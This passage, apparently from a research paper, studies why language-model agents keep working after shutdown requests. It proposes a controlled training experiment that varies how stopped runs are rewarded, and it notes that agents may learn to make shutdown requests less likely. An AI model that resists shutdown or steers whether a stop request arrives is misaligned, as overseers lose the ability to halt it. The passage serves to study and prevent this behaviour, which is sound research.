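None of these tests can show whether the behaviour came from how stopped runs were recorded in training. The models differ in how their developers handled stopped runs, but also in size, data, rewards and safety training. A model that continues working might have learned this from penalties for unfinished runs, from human texts about perseverance, or from ordinary rewards for completed tasks. Testing more models after training wouldn't separate these causes.

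A controlled comparison would start from one model and train several copies on the same tasks, with shutdown requests at the same points. Only the record of each stopped run would differ:

- One copy would receive a score of 0, as for a failure.
- For another, the developers would remove stopped runs before calculating the group average.
- A third would receive an estimate of what the run would have earned if it had continued.
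- A fourth would receive a reward for stopping.
- A control copy would train without any requests.

Researchers would repeat the training several times for each copy, then test the copies on new tasks and new wordings, with and without clear instructions about priority. They would also need tasks in which the agent can affect whether a request arrives, because the theory predicts the largest difference there. A copy that receives 0 for stopped runs should learn to make requests less likely, while one that receives the value of continuing should have little reason to. If all the copies behaved alike, the treatment of stopped runs would matter less for language models than it does in the two-state problem.

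Cullen and colleagues' comparison of DReST with an ordinary reward has this form, because both versions start from the same model. But it compares reward functions, not ways of recording a human shutdown. A comparison of ways of recording shutdown would need many responses if non-compliance rates were as low as those in ShutdownMod. Distinguishing a rate of 1% from 2% takes about 2,300 independent responses per copy at conventional levels of statistical confidence, and more if many responses come from the same task.
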